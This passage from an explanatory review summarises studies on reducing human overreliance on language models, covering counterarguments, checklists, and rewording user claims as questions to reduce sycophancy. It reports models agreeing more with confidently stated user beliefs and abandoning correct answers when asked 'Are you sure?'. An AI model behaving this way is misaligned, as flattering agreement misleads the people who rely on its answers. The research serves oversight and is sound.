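Another proposal is to show people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Psychologists have found that considering the opposite can reduce confirmation bias, and a language model can write the opposing case in seconds. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the idea as part of research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do.

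Their first study had 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read an argument by the model for each answer. All participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

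| After talking to the model | Without the two arguments | With the two arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 69% | 73% |
| Typical increase in the odds given to the model's answer | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |
| Brier score (error in stated probabilities, lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments made people defer less. Someone who began at even odds would typically end up 74% sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments answered correctly more often, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. But the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and neither group beat the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

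The worse Brier score has a simple explanation. The model was right on three questions in four, so people who trusted it were usually right to be confident, and doubt cost the others points. The same trade-off applies to accuracy. If a model is right a share *a* of the time, and a second argument raises accuracy by g points when the model is wrong but lowers it by l points when the model is right, then

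change in overall accuracy = (1 − a) × g − a × l

If a model is right 75% of the time, a loss of 4 points on its right answers cancels a gain of 12 on its wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, a loss of about 0.6 points cancels the same gain. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss in this study, but if a developer shows counterarguments beside every answer from a very accurate model, even a small loss could cancel the gain.

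In the second study, people had more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a checklist written by GPT-4. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for instance, the checklist included looking up the exact meaning of two verbs.

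The lists did not help. People with them got 73% of the questions right and people without them 74%, while GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to help a non-expert. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they did their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

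Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People expected the model to be right, and may have counted support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but misleading evidence online could also have raised people's confidence in the wrong answer to some questions, whether or not they had seen an AI's answer. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI's answer and also got 73% right. A larger group like this could show whether people still become more confident in the same wrong answers when they haven't seen them from a model.

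In these studies, everyone who saw a model's answer had first recorded their own, so the results also show a limit of answering first. In the first study, people's unaided answers were right only 55% of the time, barely above chance. Writing down a guess didn't give them a firm view to set against the model's.

For the same reason, more arguments will not help readers who can't tell a good argument from a bad one. In the first study, noticing a contradiction often helped. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a person ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the model contradicting itself, combined what they learned from several lines of questioning, or did both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation.

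A second answer from the same model can provide that kind of clue. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small interview study in which people answered factual questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They trusted it less when it changed its answer, as when it dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, and trusted it more when it repeated its answer. Trusting repeated answers more is risky because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time. An interface that displayed "5 out of 5 attempts agree" would then make the error look like a well-checked fact.

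### Turning claims into questions

A developer can give the model less to agree with, instead of helping users to resist its agreement. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten claims. "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became, among others, a plain statement, a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them, and two language models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

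Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to claims scored higher by 24% of the scale, and the more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was. The researchers then tried automatically rewording the claims as questions. In one version, the model reworded the claim itself before answering. In another, a separate model reworded the claim and passed the question to the model that answered.

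| Treatment of the user's claim | Estimated sycophancy (statistical scale, lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model restates the claim as a question | 0.16 |
| A separate model restates it | −0.55 |

Both kinds of rewording worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had only a small effect, smaller than that of the instruction. Users can apply the main finding themselves by asking "Is X true?" instead of stating that X is true.

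A low score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, though. A neutral question contains no opinion, so an answer to it can hardly be scored as agreeing with one. The questions also had no clear right answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether the advice improved. Two of the tested models also served as graders, so they marked some of their own work. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of its study, *Ask Don't Tell*, adds that the prompts were artificial, each conversation had only one reply, and the study didn't test how rewording affects users' satisfaction.

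Rewording can also discard information the model needs. Changing "I'm convinced my sister is avoiding me" to "Is the user's sister avoiding the user?" removes the sign that the user is worried. A developer could keep the facts and feelings and remove only the conclusion, but the rewriting model would have to distinguish them from it.

A cruder method leaves the message unchanged and supplies the first words of the model's reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* started replies with "Wait a minute" and let the models continue. The models then challenged false statements more often, but they also challenged more true ones. In English, some models challenged false statements as often as they did when asked directly whether the statements were true.

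Those false alarms matter more when users are usually right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages contain a false claim and 900 a true one. If the added words raise the rate of challenge from 65% to 85% for false claims and from 2% to 5% for true ones, the model corrects 20 more errors and wrongly disputes 27 more true claims. A developer might therefore add the words only where an uncorrected error would do serious harm.

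A "check again" button meant to catch sycophancy could cause it if the button asks the model "Are you sure?" *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which that question made models abandon correct answers. A model may take the question as a sign that the user disagrees. The developer could instead have the button send the original question to a new conversation and show both answers.

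### Ratings of the more demanding designs

People tend to dislike designs that require more effort from them. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder and liked and trusted less.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) measured the burden of six designs that slow a chatbot down. People reported significantly more mental demand, effort and frustration with each design than with plain ChatGPT. The increase ranged from 2.3 points on a workload questionnaire for the mildest design to 7.6 for the harshest. One participant complained of losing access to a reply before finishing it and having to reveal it again, which they called "a waste of time".

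A design that requires more effort doesn't always take more time. In Su and colleagues' experiment, participants reported more effort when they had to take a position first than when they used the ordinary chatbot, but their total time on the two tasks was about the same. People also don't always prefer the easier design. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, questions about assumptions worked best and added no mental load, but people rated questions about changed steps as more helpful.

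Rewording happens out of sight and requires no extra work from the user, but it may still lower satisfaction by making answers less agreeable. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the objective chatbot than with the ordinary one, although it required no more work.

A company that tests several interface designs and keeps the best-rated one is doing a kind of best-of-N selection on interfaces instead of answers. If people give lower ratings to designs that protect them more, the company will tend to pick the least protective design, even if it never trains the model on the ratings. A company choosing this way would have picked the less effective of Ghosh and colleagues' two kinds of question.

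In Su and colleagues' experiment, people who had to take a position sent 7.7 messages on average, compared with 3.4 for people using the ordinary chatbot. A company that counts messages might therefore have kept a design that a satisfaction survey would have rejected. Neither message counts nor satisfaction ratings measure whether people caught more mistakes. The company could test this by giving consenting testers answers with known errors and counting how many errors they accept under each design. It could then use ratings to choose between designs that protect people about equally well.

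The demanding version of the interface could also be an optional setting, so that people who find it annoying could avoid it. But the people who turn it on would probably be those who enjoy mental effort, and those who accept answers without checking would continue to do so.
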